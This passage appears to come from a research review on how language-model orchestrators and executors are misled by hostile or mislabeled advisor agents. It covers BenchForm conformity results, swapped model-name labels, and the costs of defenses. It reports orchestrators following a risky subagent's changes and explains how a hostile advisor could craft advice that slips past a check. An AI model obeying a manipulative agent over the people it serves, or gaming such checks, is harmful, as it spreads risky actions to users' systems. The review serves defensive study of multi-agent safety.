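Labels can have a larger effect when a model must choose whom to consult. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators, models that divide a job among four subagents and decide whose response to follow. Like the executor, the orchestrator makes the decision, but the subagents carry out the changes. In each of 1,890 tasks, one subagent had a risky goal and the other three were honest. The prompt correctly showed, swapped or hid each subagent's model name, capability tier or family relation to the orchestrator.

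The orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on final decisions was smaller. The risky response determined what was done in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. In the examples Mao and colleagues give, the underlying models changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

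The orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average when another subagent contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases with one agent program and 55.4% with another. The same model chose almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, where the prompt stated how reliable each partner was.

### A misleading track record

An advisor's past behavior can be as misleading as its label, as in Sobel's model of an enemy that tells the truth until a lie is worthwhile. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested both misleadingly good and misleadingly bad records with BenchForm, a benchmark with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and six scripted peers. In the Trust protocol, the peers are right in earlier rounds and then all give the same wrong answer to the current question. In the Doubt protocol, they are wrong in earlier rounds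 and right in the current one. The model never gets feedback on which answers were right.

The table shows how often a model that answered correctly alone answered incorrectly with peers present. In the first column, the peers are wrong and have no track record.

| Model | Wrong peers | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
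| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The Doubt result is surprising because the models had already given the right answer alone, yet they often abandoned it when peers with a bad record agreed with it.

Doubt errors are less reasonable than errors made by trusting the peers. After five right answers, the Beta count estimates the peers' reliability at 86%, so even an ideal executor would follow them into error unless it was more than 86% sure of its own answer. After five wrong answers, the estimate is 14%. If a question has four options and the peers always agree, so that they count as one advisor, their support should halve the odds of the answer they name. An executor that gave its answer a probability of 0.6 and each alternative 0.13 should still keep its answer after the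 peers support it. Llama3-70B also made Doubt errors about 62% of the time after only one earlier round, which is very weak evidence against its peers.

### Whether newer models do better

BenchForm's models date from 2024, so evidence on newer models comes from experiments with other designs. Some newer models are much harder to sway with bare answers. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment with four wrong peers, the older Mixtral-8x7B gave up 59.0% of its right answers on MMLU, while Qwen3.6-35B gave up only 3.4%. On SimpleQA, where models know less, Qwen3.6-35B still gave up 43.8%. Release date doesn't reliably predict resistance, since Granite 4.1 30B, also from 2026, gave up 21.5% on MMLU.

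Newer models may also weigh a source's ability more than its type. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated its experiments with newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models favored algorithms over human experts less often than earlier models had, and the larger ones were more likely to bet on the stronger predictor.

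Models still check a partner with a good record less after it starts to fail. In Chen's escape game, a scripted teammate was right for three games and then failed twice. Claude Opus 4.6 increased its checks from 1.3 to 2.5 per game, which was still about half as many as it made without a memory of earlier games.

Hostile advice misled the models that Robinson and colleagues tested, even though the models were all recent. A model that resists a bare wrong answer may therefore still accept one that comes with a plausible argument.

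### What the defenses cost

A defense also has a cost when the advisor is honest. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, the warning lowered success with helpful advice by 15.6 points and the harness lowered it by 17.2. If all errors are equally harmful, their averages imply the following choices:

| Share of advice that is hostile | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about 32% | Use the advice with no defense |
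| About 32% to 39% | Use the harness |
| Above about 39% | Ignore the advisor |

The warning is never the best option. It makes the executor more suspicious of all advice, much like the prompts on Hussain and Nielbo's Resistance–Receptivity frontier. A developer mainly worried about viruses or scams would add protection sooner, because a virus or scam does more harm than a missed improvement.

Other instructions are also unreliable. Asking models to reflect on their answers roughly halved Llama3-70B's errors under the Trust protocol, but raised Qwen2-72B's error rate from 30.5% to 45.0%. *GradeTrap* (2026) told vision-language models to ignore a conflicting answer on the page. The models mostly ignored it when it was presented as a student's answer, but were more likely to adopt it when the heading labeled it the official key.

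Mao and colleagues tested three defenses for orchestrators: hiding the labels, proving they are genuine, and requiring a check before any change. They ran the Minimax-M3 model in three agent programs. The table gives the average time per task and a harm score for the final result, where higher is worse.

| Defense | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6, 153 s | 16.7, 285 s | 20.6, 132 s |
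| Hide labels | 18.1, 270 s | 14.4, 287 s | 22.1, 160 s |
| Prove labels genuine | 24.1, 266 s | 16.9, 269 s | 23.4, 139 s |
| Check before acting | 17.3, 341 s | 17.7, 370 s | 21.6, 187 s |

Mao and colleagues favor hiding labels, which improved 20 of their 24 measures but reduced final harm in only one of the three programs. Proving that labels were genuine increased harm in all three, presumably because a verified name makes an advisor more credible without making its advice safer.

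Every task included a risky subagent, so the experiment can't show how much hiding labels would reduce accuracy when all the subagents are honest. The reduction depends on how well the labels identify the better advisor. Suppose one advisor is right 90% of the time and another 60%. An executor with accurate labels can follow the better advisor and be right 90% of the time. If the labels are hidden and it has to choose at random, it is right 75% of the time. Hiding the labels would improve its accuracy only if they pointed to the worse advisor more than half the time.

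Checking before acting took 30% to 123% longer, but risk spread less often when corrections came early. When all four subagents had replied and the orchestrator had evidence against one of them, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterward. Orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases when the correction came from the same model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from a different one.

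How much a check helps or hurts with an honest advisor also depends on how accurate the advisor is. In the earlier copying example, the rough check would lower success from 100% to 96% if the advice were always right, and raise it from zero to 42% if the advice were always wrong. A hostile advisor that knows the check could choose wrong advice that passes it, and the executor would then lose much of that protection.
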